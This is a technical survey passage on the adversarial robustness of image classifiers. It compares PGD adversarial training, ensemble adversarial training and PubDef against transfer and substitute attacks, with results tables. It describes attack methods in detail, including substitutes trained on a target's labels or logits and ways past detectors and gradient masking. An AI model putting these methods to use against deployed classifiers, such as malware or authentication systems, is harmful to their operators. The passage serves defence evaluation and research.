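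The last row is the most relevant to the 2016 attack, in which the substitute had no defence. Against such a substitute, the CIFAR-10 network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A second set of tests shows how much of this robustness came from the training method. In the table below, each target is a wide network, and each substitute is a separately trained network of the same architecture. All attacks use seven-step PGD at 8/255.

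| How the target was trained | Clean accuracy | Direct attack | Undefended substitute | PGD-trained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 64.2% |

The same kind of attack that reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Training on FGSM examples gave partial protection, as Tramèr and colleagues also found on ImageNet. The substitute shared the target's architecture, which normally helps an attacker.

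Only attacks made with a defended substitute did much harm to the PGD-trained target, and such a substitute was a poor choice for attacking the ordinary target. A later section covers attackers who use defended substitutes.

Part of the protection seems to come from a change in the direction of the input gradients. Mądry and colleagues measured the angles between the input gradients of two separately trained copies of an MNIST network. The gradients were somewhat aligned when the copies were trained normally, but much less so when they were adversarially trained on FGSM examples. In the distance formula, adversarial training had lowered the cosine as well as increased the margin, so a substitute whose gradients aligned better with the target's could undo part of the protection.

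### What raised the records

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best model on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Its robust accuracy is almost 30 percentage points higher than that of the 2017 network.

Comparing leaderboard entries that differ in as few ways as possible shows where most of that came from. In names such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the network's depth (34 layers) and the second is its width (10 times the standard).

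| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2017 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no extra data | 44.04% → 58.04% |
| Extra training data added | WideResNet-70-16, same 2020 paper | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Network size, from PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-106-16 | One million synthetic images, same 2021 paper | 56.66% → 64.58% |
| 100 million synthetic images from 2021 replaced by 50 million from 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% → 70.69% |
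| Architecture redesigned for robustness | 50 million synthetic images, similar size | 70.69% → 71.07% |

These gains overlap, so they can't be added up. Data appears to matter at least as much as anything else. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network trained repeatedly on adversarial versions of them starts to memorise them. Researchers now use image generators to produce more. Newer synthetic images gave better results than older ones with half as many images, although the 2023 entry may also differ in training details. The current record used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

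Larger networks also help, with diminishing returns. In the 2021 comparison, going from a WideResNet-70-16 to a WideResNet-106-16 added only 0.38 points. The redesigned architecture gained the same amount.

For small networks without synthetic data, progress has been slower. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares recent methods on PreActResNet-18, a network of 11 million weights. One of the stronger baselines, from 2020, reaches 50.09% robust and 81.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On RobustBench, the same architecture trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50% robust and 87.35% clean accuracy.

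The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255, half as large. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists the leading defended models at the end of 2024. Swin-L, a large vision transformer, ranked first with 59.56% robust accuracy. A convolutional network of almost the same size, trained in the same way, had 58.48%, so the choice of architecture made little difference. Versions of each with fewer than half as many weights scored about three points lower.

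The training recipe seems to matter more. These models combine adversarial training with heavy image augmentation, weight averaging and extensive pretraining. A WideResNet-50-2 with plain adversarial training had 38.14%, while a slightly larger convolutional network trained with the full recipe had 55.82%. The second network also has a more modern design, and the list doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the recipe.

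### Where transfer beat the standard attacks

One defence listed on RobustBench is more vulnerable to a transfer attack than to AutoAttack, although transfer is expected to be the weaker attack. The defence adds a neural ODE block to an adversarially trained network, intended to pull perturbed inputs back towards a stable state. The combined model had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% on adversarial examples made on the original network without the block.

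That seven-point gap is the sign of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. The block made the model harder to attack directly, but an attacker could get around this by attacking the network underneath. With the transferred examples included, the model is a little less robust than some models with the same architecture and no such block.

A less severe case is MeanSparse, which filters the internal signals of an already trained network. Applied to the record-holding model, it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Attackers then replaced the filter with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's. Both cases involve a component added to an adversarially trained network, and neither is evidence against the training itself.

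### Modern transfer attacks against defended targets

The transfer attacks of 2017 were weak by current standards, so the old tables may flatter the defence. Djilani and colleagues tested newer ones. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255 and counted how often the attack changed the target's answer. For most of the attacks the substitute was an undefended WideResNet-50-2. Their main set included:

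- transfer attacks that use only a substitute, such as LGV, which collects many slightly different versions of the substitute's weights and attacks them all
- two hybrids, BASES and TREMBA, which combine several substitutes with queries to the target
- two attacks that use only queries, including Square, the black-box member of AutoAttack

Even at this small budget, the best of these attacks often fooled an ordinary ResNet-50. LGV succeeded on about 90% of images, TREMBA on 89.56% and BASES on 81.08%. The next table gives success rates on three adversarially trained networks, the first two with plain adversarial training and the third, Swin-L, with the full recipe.

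| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (mostly white-box) | 50.53% | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Best of ten transfer attacks | 2.27% | 2.92% | 1.14% |
| BASES | 2.36% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 4.06% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| Square | 20.58% | 16.05% | 8.65% |

Transfer attacks almost stopped working against adversarially trained models. A plain ResNet-50 from 2020 lost only 3% to the best attack with an undefended substitute, although AutoAttack fooled it on 44% of images. Square, which needs no substitute, did better than every attack that used one.

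Giving the nine transfer attacks in one comparison five times as many steps raised their success against the defended ResNet-50 by at most about three points, so a lack of computing time does not explain their weak results. The choice of substitute mattered more. Using defended substitutes raised BASES's success rate against Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55%, still less than half of AutoAttack's rate.

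A larger budget helps the attacker, though by how much is unclear. Djilani and colleagues found that substitute-based attacks still mostly failed when the budget was quadrupled to 16/255, with only TREMBA succeeding more than 30% of the time. They also report a 79% success rate for Square, but they appear to attribute it to the defended network at 16/255 in one place and to the undefended network in another.

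Wang and colleagues provide a second test at 16/255. One of the thirteen models in their 2026 benchmark is adversarially trained, and the substitute is an undefended ResNet-50. A basic ten-step attack has a 39.7% success rate against the adversarially trained model, but this overstates the attack's effect because it counts every wrong answer, including mistakes the model would have made anyway. Several very weak attacks all score just under 40%, which suggests that this is roughly the model's error rate on unaltered images.

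By that measure, adding momentum to the ten-step attack gained about one point, and most of the newer attacks gained between one and ten. The exception was OPS, which averages over many transformed images and perturbed copies of the attack's starting point. It reached 60.9%, about 21 points above the floor. OPS fooled ordinary networks on more than 90% of images. It also succeeded more often against the four other defended models, which rely on cleaning up the image or adding noise to it, with rates from 69.4% to 98.1%.

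Adversarial training therefore remains the most resistant of these defences, even to the best current transfer attack at four times the usual ImageNet budget. The 2024 results may be out of date, though, because Djilani and colleagues did not include OPS, which gains 21 points at 16/255 and might also beat the 3% at 4/255.

### Why a high score on transferred examples proves little

Transfer tests are easy to pass, so they provide limited evidence about a defended network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provided an unusually clear example in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, although they drew a different conclusion. They compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. SGD applies the gradient with momentum, AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, and Muon evens out the update across directions in each weight matrix.

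They trained CIFAR-10 networks with each method, then attacked them directly with 100-step PGD and with PGD examples made on an undefended PreActResNet-18. The perturbation budget was 8/255. The table shows results for WideResNet-34-10.

| Optimiser and kind of change used in training | Clean accuracy | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD | Lost to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, limit on each pixel | 80.02% | 46.53% | 76.38% | 3.6 points |
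| AdamW, limit on each pixel | 69.92% | 44.56% | 66.64% | 3.3 points |
| Muon, limit on each pixel | 83.16% | 49.41% | 79.83% | 3.3 points |
| Muon, limit on total length | 89.97% | 28.77% | 86.86% | 3.1 points |

Transferred examples lower every network's accuracy by three to four points (last column), so the ranking on these examples seems to reflect mostly clean accuracy. Yan and colleagues instead took Muon's high scores on them as a sign of stronger robustness across models. Muon's advantage under direct attack is real but much smaller, at about three points over SGD.

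The network in the last row was trained on changes limited in total length, so it was poorly prepared for an attack that may alter every pixel by up to 8/255. Its accuracy under the direct attack was only 28.77%, yet it scored higher on transferred examples than any of the three networks trained for this threat. Someone who chose a model on the transfer results alone would therefore pick the one least robust to the direct attack.

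The same thing happens during a single training run. Late in adversarial training, networks often keep improving on the training images while their robust accuracy on new images falls, which researchers call robust overfitting. The SGD network in the first row fell from 44.11% at its best to 37.23% at the end of training under AutoAttack, while its accuracy on transferred examples rose from 76.38% to 79.48% and its clean accuracy also rose. The usual remedy is to keep the version that did best under a direct attack on held-out images.

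The substitute attack was also mild, using plain PGD on a single substitute with a different architecture from the target. Yan and colleagues reported no result for an undefended target on the same examples, so the table doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the defence.

### Larger budgets and other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects a network against the perturbations used in training, but less so against others. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to fix this by retraining the network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, but training failed at every budget above 0.3. Failure was inevitable at 0.5 or more because the attacker can turn every image the same grey.

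Photographs become hard to defend at much smaller perturbation budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a PreActResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD had 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the smallest of four budgets. As the budget grew, accuracy fell to 33.30%, 22.29% and then 11.48%, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 23.78% to 4.13%.

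Adversarial training can fail against an attack that limits changes to the image differently from the attack used in training. Yan and colleagues also attacked their networks with a limit of 12 on the sum of all the pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this attacker can't change them all noticeably, but can change a dozen of them from one extreme to the other. Training against a limit on each pixel had not included such changes.

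| Training of WideResNet-34-10 with SGD | Clean accuracy | Limit on each pixel (8/255) | Limit on the sum (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a limit on each pixel | 80.02% | 44.11% | 7.95% |
| Against a limit on the sum | 47.59% | 19.39% | 33.27% |
| Against both, one kind per batch | 78.19% | 38.18% | 50.51% |

Training on both kinds of change fixed most of the problem, but the network did six points worse against the original attack. The network trained only against the sum did unusually badly in this run; other architectures reached more than 50% with the same training. A defender therefore has to decide in advance which changes to expect, and an attacker can choose others.

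The MNIST network seemed to be an exception, because Mądry and colleagues found that it also kept good accuracy when they limited only the total length (ℓ2 norm) of the change, even at 4.5. There is some reason to doubt that result. A filter that outputs zero below a threshold also has zero gradient there, so PGD's gradients don't show that brightening a dark pixel enough would pass the threshold. This hardly matters within the training budget, which allows no change that large. A limit on total length does allow such changes to a few pixels, so PGD may have missed adversarial examples.

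Some changes fit no such limit. The 20-degree rotation that Tramèr and colleagues used against the MNIST network barely affects a person's ability to read a digit, but it changes many pixels by a large amount. RobustBench ranks models only against changes of limited size, measured per pixel or by total length, and its maintainers named other kinds of change as a future extension. Its leaderboard therefore doesn't measure how well a model handles a sticker, a shadow or a change of viewpoint. Mądry and colleagues had also called for better measures of whether two images look alike to a person.

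### Clean accuracy and computation

The record-holding CIFAR-10 network has nearly closed the gap in clean accuracy, scoring 93.68%, about a point below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard. But it needed a far larger network and 300 million extra images, and an ordinary network with the same advantages might also improve. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with the best ordinary classifiers, but cautions that the ordinary ones come in many architectures, so the difference in accuracy is not due to adversarial training alone.

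Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one recovers clean accuracy more efficiently. One such mixture on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 95.19% clean accuracy, higher than the undefended network's, and 69.71% robust accuracy.

However, this is a poor trade-off against substitute attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested a mixture of the same kind on ImageNet. It ranked second against AutoAttack, with 58.50% robust accuracy, but seven of the substitute attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training, whose robust accuracy was at least 20 points lower. This is probably because the ordinary half of the mixture shares weaknesses with the ordinary substitutes that attackers use.

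Multi-step adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Yan and colleagues needed about 52 hours on a consumer graphics card to train one WideResNet-34-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks, whichever optimiser they used. ImageNet takes far more computation, which limited them to one architecture, ResNet-50. The robust accuracy of their best run there fell from a peak of 22.22% to 8.40% by the end of training. Much of this computation goes towards protection against an attacker with direct access to the model. When the substitute was undefended, plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 had already cut the success rate of the ten transfer attacks to below 3%.

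## Adversarial training on examples made by other models

PGD training requires heavy computation and lowers clean accuracy. A defender who expects only substitute attacks can try to avoid both problems by collecting a few fixed models, as an attacker would, and training on adversarial examples made on them. Researchers call these fixed models source models.

### Ensemble adversarial training

In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy for gradient masking. In one-step adversarial training, the network's weights θ appear twice in the loss:

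L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

The first θ determines how the network classifies the perturbed image, and the second determines what the perturbation is. Training can lower the loss through either, and the curvature described in the section on one-step attacks comes from the second. If a fixed source model with weights θ_s makes the example, the loss is

L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ_s, x, y)), y)

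Changing θ no longer changes the example, so the network can lower the loss only by classifying it correctly. A source model without the ripple would keep producing images that the rippled network misclassifies, and training would have to correct those errors.

Tramèr and colleagues made half of each training batch adversarial with a one-step attack. For each batch, they chose at random whether to compute the attack on the network being trained or on one of the fixed models. They tested two ImageNet architectures. For Inception v3, the fixed models were an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, with an Inception ResNet v2 added in a second version. For Inception ResNet v2, they were an ordinary Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception ResNet v2.

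They then attacked each network with examples from three other models that were not used in training. The last column of the table below gives each network's highest error rate across 20 such attacks, with perturbations of at most 16/256.

| Network | Source of training examples | Clean error | Direct one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
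| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The worst transferred attack raised Inception ResNet v2's error by 14.7 points after ordinary one-step training and by 6.8 points after ensemble training. The gap between transferred and direct attacks, a sign of gradient masking, shrank from 13 points to one. Adding a third fixed model hardly improved Inception v3's resistance to transfer, and it made the direct attack much stronger because the network trained on fewer of its own adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ensemble training helped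 mainly by generating attacks separately from the network being trained, and that the variety of source models added little.

The networks had no protection against stronger, multi-step white-box attacks, under which their error rates were similar to those of the one-step network. Tramèr and colleagues, like Kurakin and colleagues, thought this weakness mattered little against black-box attackers as long as multi-step examples rarely transferred. The strongest transferred attacks in their tests were single FGSM steps.

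They also gave a theoretical reason to expect protection against new attacks. In outline, it bounds the loss on an attack that the network has not seen:

loss on new attack ≤ loss on training attacks + discrepancy + terms that shrink with more data

The discrepancy is the largest change in any two networks' rate of agreement between images made by the training attacks and images made by the new one. If the networks are flexible enough to agree on one set of images and disagree on the other, the discrepancy can be close to 1, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing. The bound does give the condition for the defence to work, which is that future attacks must resemble the ones in training.

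### The 2017 competition and what came after

A competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017 tested defences against attacks that other participants had submitted. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without any attack.

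Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and most of the final entries built on it. The final winner, which used a method for removing perturbations from images, also averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The best worst-case result, 53.6%, came from an entry that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the published network.

The condition about future attacks failed within three years. In April 2020 Tramèr and colleagues amended their paper to report that newer transfer attacks greatly reduced their networks' accuracy. The strongest, by Wu and others, reduced the accuracy of the Inception ResNet v2 to 22%, compared with 73% under the worst attack in the original tests. Ensemble training still helped against these attacks, but much less than one would expect from the 2017 figures.

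The three networks are still common test targets for transfer attacks. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) uses all three as its defended models on ImageNet-style images. Because attackers have been working on these networks for years, a high success rate against them is weak evidence that an attack works against modern defences.

### A defence against public models

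Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) returned to the idea with a narrower aim in *PubDef*. They assumed that the attacker can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but cannot train a model or send the target a long series of queries. The defender keeps the target's weights secret and knows which public models exist.

An attack is then a choice of public model and algorithm, so the contest is a game in which the attacker has a finite list of moves. Sitawarin and colleagues first worked out a simple version on CIFAR-10, with four public models and PGD as the only algorithm. The defender trains four networks, each on adversarial examples from one public model, and picks one at random for each input. Each network resists attacks from its own source model well and attacks from the others less well. If both sides choose their probabilities optimally, the defender's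 average accuracy is 73.0%.

Training a single network on examples from all four models did much better. Its loss is

L(θ, x, y) + Σ_i π_i · L(θ, x_i, y)

where x_i is the example from attack i and π_i the weight that the defender gives that attack. With equal weights, the network's accuracy against the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. There is no known efficient way to find the best weights in this version of the game, but picking one attack at random at each training step worked about as well as more elaborate schemes.

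Training on every public model would be expensive, so the defender needs a small set that stands in for the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a public model had been trained mattered more than its architecture. They sorted the models into four groups:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training with a limit on each pixel
- adversarial training with a limit on the total length of the change
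- training for robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur

They took one model from each group, usually the most robust. They then tested the defence against all the public models and replaced a chosen model if another in its group did more damage. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the defence used three source models because the third group had no suitable public models.

### Results against 264 attacks

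The test combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms. Sitawarin and colleagues report accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations, a stricter measure than an average. The baseline for each dataset is a strong adversarially trained network of the same architecture from RobustBench.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
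|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef's most attractive result is its clean accuracy. It lost 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet, while adversarial training lost 11 and 17. On CIFAR-10, the higher clean accuracy accounts for about half of PubDef's 20-point lead under attack. The other half comes from greater resistance, since the worst attack lowered PubDef's accuracy by 7.5 points and the adversarially trained network's by 16.5.

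The leads on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are probably too large. On both datasets, the public models available to the attacker include one with the same authors, year and architecture as the baseline. Unless Sitawarin and colleagues left that model out when they attacked the baseline, the strongest "transfer" attack on the baseline was a white-box attack. The ImageNet figure fits this explanation. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled a plain adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 43.84% of images. At that rate, accuracy would fall from 63.0% to about 35%, close to the reported 36.2%. A company that trained its own robust network and kept it private would not face a white-box attack.

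PubDef trained only on PGD examples from three or four models, yet it remained robust to the other 260 or so combinations. Accuracy under the worst of all 264 was lower than under the attacks used in training by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The other public models were not entirely new on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because the swapping step had already used them. Attacks on several public models at once did no better than the best single-model attack.

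Training on examples from all 24 models instead of four raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred examples occupy only a small part of the space of possible changes, so a few of them represent the rest.

Another experiment used a training loss that directly penalised any similarity between the network's input gradients and those of the fixed public models, and also penalised large gradients. The network reached 49.9% accuracy under the worst attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.6% for PubDef. Training on adversarial examples evidently teaches a network more about which directions to resist than penalising gradient similarity does.

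### Substitutes from a group missing in training

The best evidence on unfamiliar substitutes comes from Sitawarin and colleagues, who left one group of models out of training on CIFAR-10 and then attacked with all the public models.

| Group left out | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary training | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Adversarial training, limit on each pixel | 95.3% | 80.6% |
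| Adversarial training, limit on total length | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Training for robustness to corruptions | 94.9% | 56.9% |

The most damaging attack always came from the group left out of training. When either of the last two groups was left out, PubDef did worse than the adversarially trained network, which scored 68.8% without seeing any of the source models. Protection against other kinds of model was also uneven. Training on a single corruption-robust model gave over 80% accuracy against ordinary substitutes, but a source model adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel gave little protection against those trained with a limit on the total length of the change.

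A defender can't know whether the four groups will still cover next year's public models. Someone may publish a network trained in a new way, and the defended network could become vulnerable to it without any change in clean accuracy. Attacks are also becoming easier to run. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) proposes an ensemble attack meant to improve transfer without using more resources.

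Test results also depend on the choice of substitute models. *TransferBench*, a benchmark of attacks that use several substitutes, concludes that earlier evaluations were systematically biased, partly because they ignored how the choice of substitutes affects transfer and how attacks perform against robust targets.

### What the defence gives up

White-box PGD with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so the network still has adversarial examples close to nearly every image, in directions that attacks on the public models don't find. In the distance formula, PubDef mostly lowers cos φ for a particular set of substitutes, while PGD training also enlarges the margin.

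The same holds for attacks that only query the target. On CIFAR-10, the score-based Square attack with 1,000 queries per image left the undefended network with 0.2% accuracy, PubDef with 8.8% and the adversarially trained network with 67.3%. A decision-based attack with the same number of queries changed the most altered pixel by an average of 0.028, 0.047 and 0.154 on the three networks, respectively.

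Sitawarin and colleagues expect other measures to stop such attacks. One option is to add random noise to every input, which disrupts attackers who look for small changes in the scores. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, PubDef was 79.8% accurate against the Square attack and 88.9% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 78.9% and 85.0% for the adversarially trained network with the same noise. This test covered only one attack with 1,000 queries, and an attacker with more queries could send each image several times and average out the noise.

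PubDef takes less computation than PGD training because its source models never change, so the defender can make all the adversarial examples in advance. If one epoch of PGD training takes time T, PubDef takes 16T to prepare the examples and 0.2T per epoch afterwards. Fifty epochs therefore take 26T instead of 50T, and the defender can reuse the examples in any number of later training runs.

### Related defences from 2025 and 2026

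In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) also aim to defend against transferred examples but use none in training. They train a network to guess at random on ordinary images and to answer correctly when a fixed trigger pattern τ is added. The deployed system adds τ to every input. Training therefore makes the loss rise steeply in the direction −τ, and Yu and colleagues hoped that a substitute's perturbations would point in other directions.

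Assuming that the loss is linear, they derived a limit on the average loss that a perturbation of size ε can cause when the trigger has size ε_t and there are C classes:

average loss ≤ (ε / ε_t) · log C

With ten classes, ε = 8/255 and ε_t = 64/255, the limit is 0.29, compared with 2.30 for random guessing. But the derivation multiplies the perturbation by the average gradient over all images, while real attackers fit each perturbation to a particular image. The limit therefore doesn't apply to such attacks, and the test results are better evidence.

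On CIFAR-10, a version of the trigger network that learns the trigger during training had 91.93% clean accuracy and averaged 83.91% over seven transfer attacks at 8/255. A network trained with PGD adversarial training had 83.31% and 82.26%. The attacks lowered the trigger network's accuracy by eight points and the adversarially trained network's by one. The adversarially trained network did better against the strongest attacks. Under L2T, it had 81.05% accuracy and the trigger network had 77.33%. The substitutes were ordinary networks, so these figures can't be compared directly with PubDef's worst-case accuracy, which covers both defended and undefended substitutes.

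*MAPE* (2026) instead trains a separate model on examples from several sources to remove perturbations, and places it in front of the classifier. It outperformed two earlier methods of this kind at protecting two classifiers that weren't used in its training. This makes it convenient for a company with many models, because none of them needs retraining.

### Where the assumption is reasonable

Sitawarin and colleagues compare their approach to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each layer covers the holes in the others. Keeping the weights secret stops white-box attacks, monitoring stops long series of queries, and PubDef defends against adversarial examples made with public models. Because PubDef depends on the other two layers, it is unsuitable for models inside phone apps or cars, where users can extract the weights.

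This defence is better suited to a model that runs on the provider's own servers, where failed attacks have consequences for the attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues mention authentication and malware detection, where a failed attack may expose the attacker immediately. The training data should also be private or expensive to collect, so that the task is hard to copy.

This last condition is the most doubtful. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) agree that transfer is the most realistic threat when weights are secret and queries are limited. But they assume that the attacker can train a substitute, because training data usually come from public sources. All three datasets on which Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef are public, so for those datasets the condition holds only for attackers who lack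 the money or skill to train a network. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could train a substitute, perhaps by having the target label the data, as in the 2016 attack.

Fenaux and colleagues also found that attackers do better when their substitute and the target either both have a defence or both lack one, so a defender can benefit from concealing whether a model is defended. For PubDef, keeping the choice of source models secret should help in the same way, since an attacker who knew which groups were missing could choose a substitute from one of them.

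For a hosted service that must keep its clean accuracy, PubDef is a clear improvement over no defence. It makes the easiest attack, downloading a model and sending the service adversarial examples made with it, much less likely to succeed. If a determined attacker would have reason to train a substitute, PGD adversarial training is the safer choice despite its lower clean accuracy, because its protection doesn't depend on the defender guessing which models the attacker will use.

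## Attacks whose substitute is defended or copies a defended target

Most of the tests so far used an ordinary substitute with no connection to the defence. An attacker who suspects a defence can do better by training the substitute on the defended target's outputs, so that it picks up some of what the defence changed, or by using a substitute that has a defence of its own.

### Learning from the defended target's answers

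In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues ran a strengthened version of the 2016 attack against nine published defences. Only BUZz's designers had tested their defence against a similar attacker. As in 2016, the attacker sees only the target's labels, but it also holds between 1% and 100% of the target's training images. The target labels these images, and the attacker trains a small convolutional network on them, enlarging the set over four rounds with Jacobian-based augmentation. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack uses about 400,000 labels.

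The table covers the full-strength attacker on CIFAR-10, who runs a many-step attack with momentum on the substitute. The undefended network classified 25.9% of the resulting images correctly. The last two columns show how many percentage points each defence added to that figure and how it changed clean accuracy. For defences that can reject an image, a rejection counts as a failed attack.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier black-box tests | Gain under attack | Clean accuracy |
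|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | Several networks vote on secretly transformed images, and any disagreement means rejection | This attack, at full strength | +66.7 | −17.1 |
| The Odds Are Odd | Adds noise and looks for suspicious shifts in the logits | None | +31.9 | −21.4 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms, four transforms | Alters the image at random before classifying it | None | +18.4 | −17.7 |
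| Feature Distillation | Compresses the image in the manner of JPEG | Substitute without queries | +13.8 | −21.5 |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with neural networks | None | +8.4 | −4.3 |
| Distribution Classifier | Classifies the spread of outputs over random resizings | Query-only attacks | −1.0 | −9.6 |
| Error-correcting codes | Replaces the softmax with codewords | None | −3.0 | −3.7 |
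| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | Transfer and decision-based attacks | −11.2 | +1.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Uses a discontinuous unit that masks gradients | Substitute without queries | −12.4 | −5.3 |

Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack that Mahmood and colleagues tried, and the two that gained more lost a lot of clean accuracy. The last row is the most relevant to gradient masking. k-Winners-Take-All's designers had claimed that it resisted substitute attacks better than ordinary ReLU networks. When the attacker trained the substitute on the original labels, without queries, the defended and undefended networks both scored about 38%. When the substitute was trained on the target's outputs, the defended network scored only 13.5%, about half the undefended network's score, so a test without queries would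 have missed this weakness.

Learning from the target didn't help against every defence. BUZz-8 scored slightly higher against the attacker with queries than against the one without. Mahmood and colleagues think that rejection leaves the substitute with less training data, since the attacker can't use images that the target refuses to label.

The attack also grew stronger when the attacker had more data. The undefended network kept 79.3% accuracy when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500 seeds and about 4,000 labels), 59.7% with a quarter of the images and 42.6% with half. The 1% setting is close to the scale of the 2016 attack, so the original method was much weaker on colour photographs than on digits.

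None of the nine defences belongs to the three families named in 2016 (Feature Distillation is unrelated to defensive distillation). Mahmood and colleagues deliberately excluded adversarial training because developers can add it to almost any other defence, making it hard to tell which part is working.

### An attacker who reads the logits

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) also gave the attacker the target's logits. The attacker still doesn't know the weights, the training data or what defence is in place. They add random noise of several strengths to copies of the images they want to attack, and record the target's logits for each copy. The substitute learns to reproduce those logits, and so learns how they change around the images being attacked. Probabilities would work less well, because rounding hides the effect of small noise.

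Using noisy copies roughly halved the average total length of a successful change on an undefended MNIST network, from 3.10 to 1.57. The average for a white-box attack was 1.25.

Hashemi and colleagues then attacked four defences that hide or block gradients, and compared the results with those of the 2016 attack:

- Random feature nullification blanks out half of the pixels at random. Its designers credited it with resisting 71.44% of adversarial digits at a budget of 0.25. The new attack fooled it on 94 of 100 digits at that budget, counting an attack as successful if it worked in most of 100 runs. The 2016 attack managed 47.
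- Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, which gradients cannot pass through. On CIFAR-10 the new attack succeeded on all 100 images, with an average length of 2.79. The 2016 attack succeeded on 7% with longer changes, averaging 3.40.
- SafetyNet adds a detector for unusual internal activity, built so that an attacker gets no gradient from it. The new attack got past both classifier and detector on 98% of digits, and the 2016 attack on none.
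- Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generator network can produce, and rejects images that have no close match. The new attack succeeded on 12 of 15 digits, and the 2016 attack on 7%.

For the two detectors, the attacker also knew that a detector existed and could read its verdict.

The thermometer result is the most relevant here because that target had also gone through PGD adversarial training. Hashemi and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change and report the average length needed, so 100% success does not mean that the training failed. The average length was 2.79, about the same as changing every colour value by 13/255, and the network had been trained to resist changes of up to 8/255.

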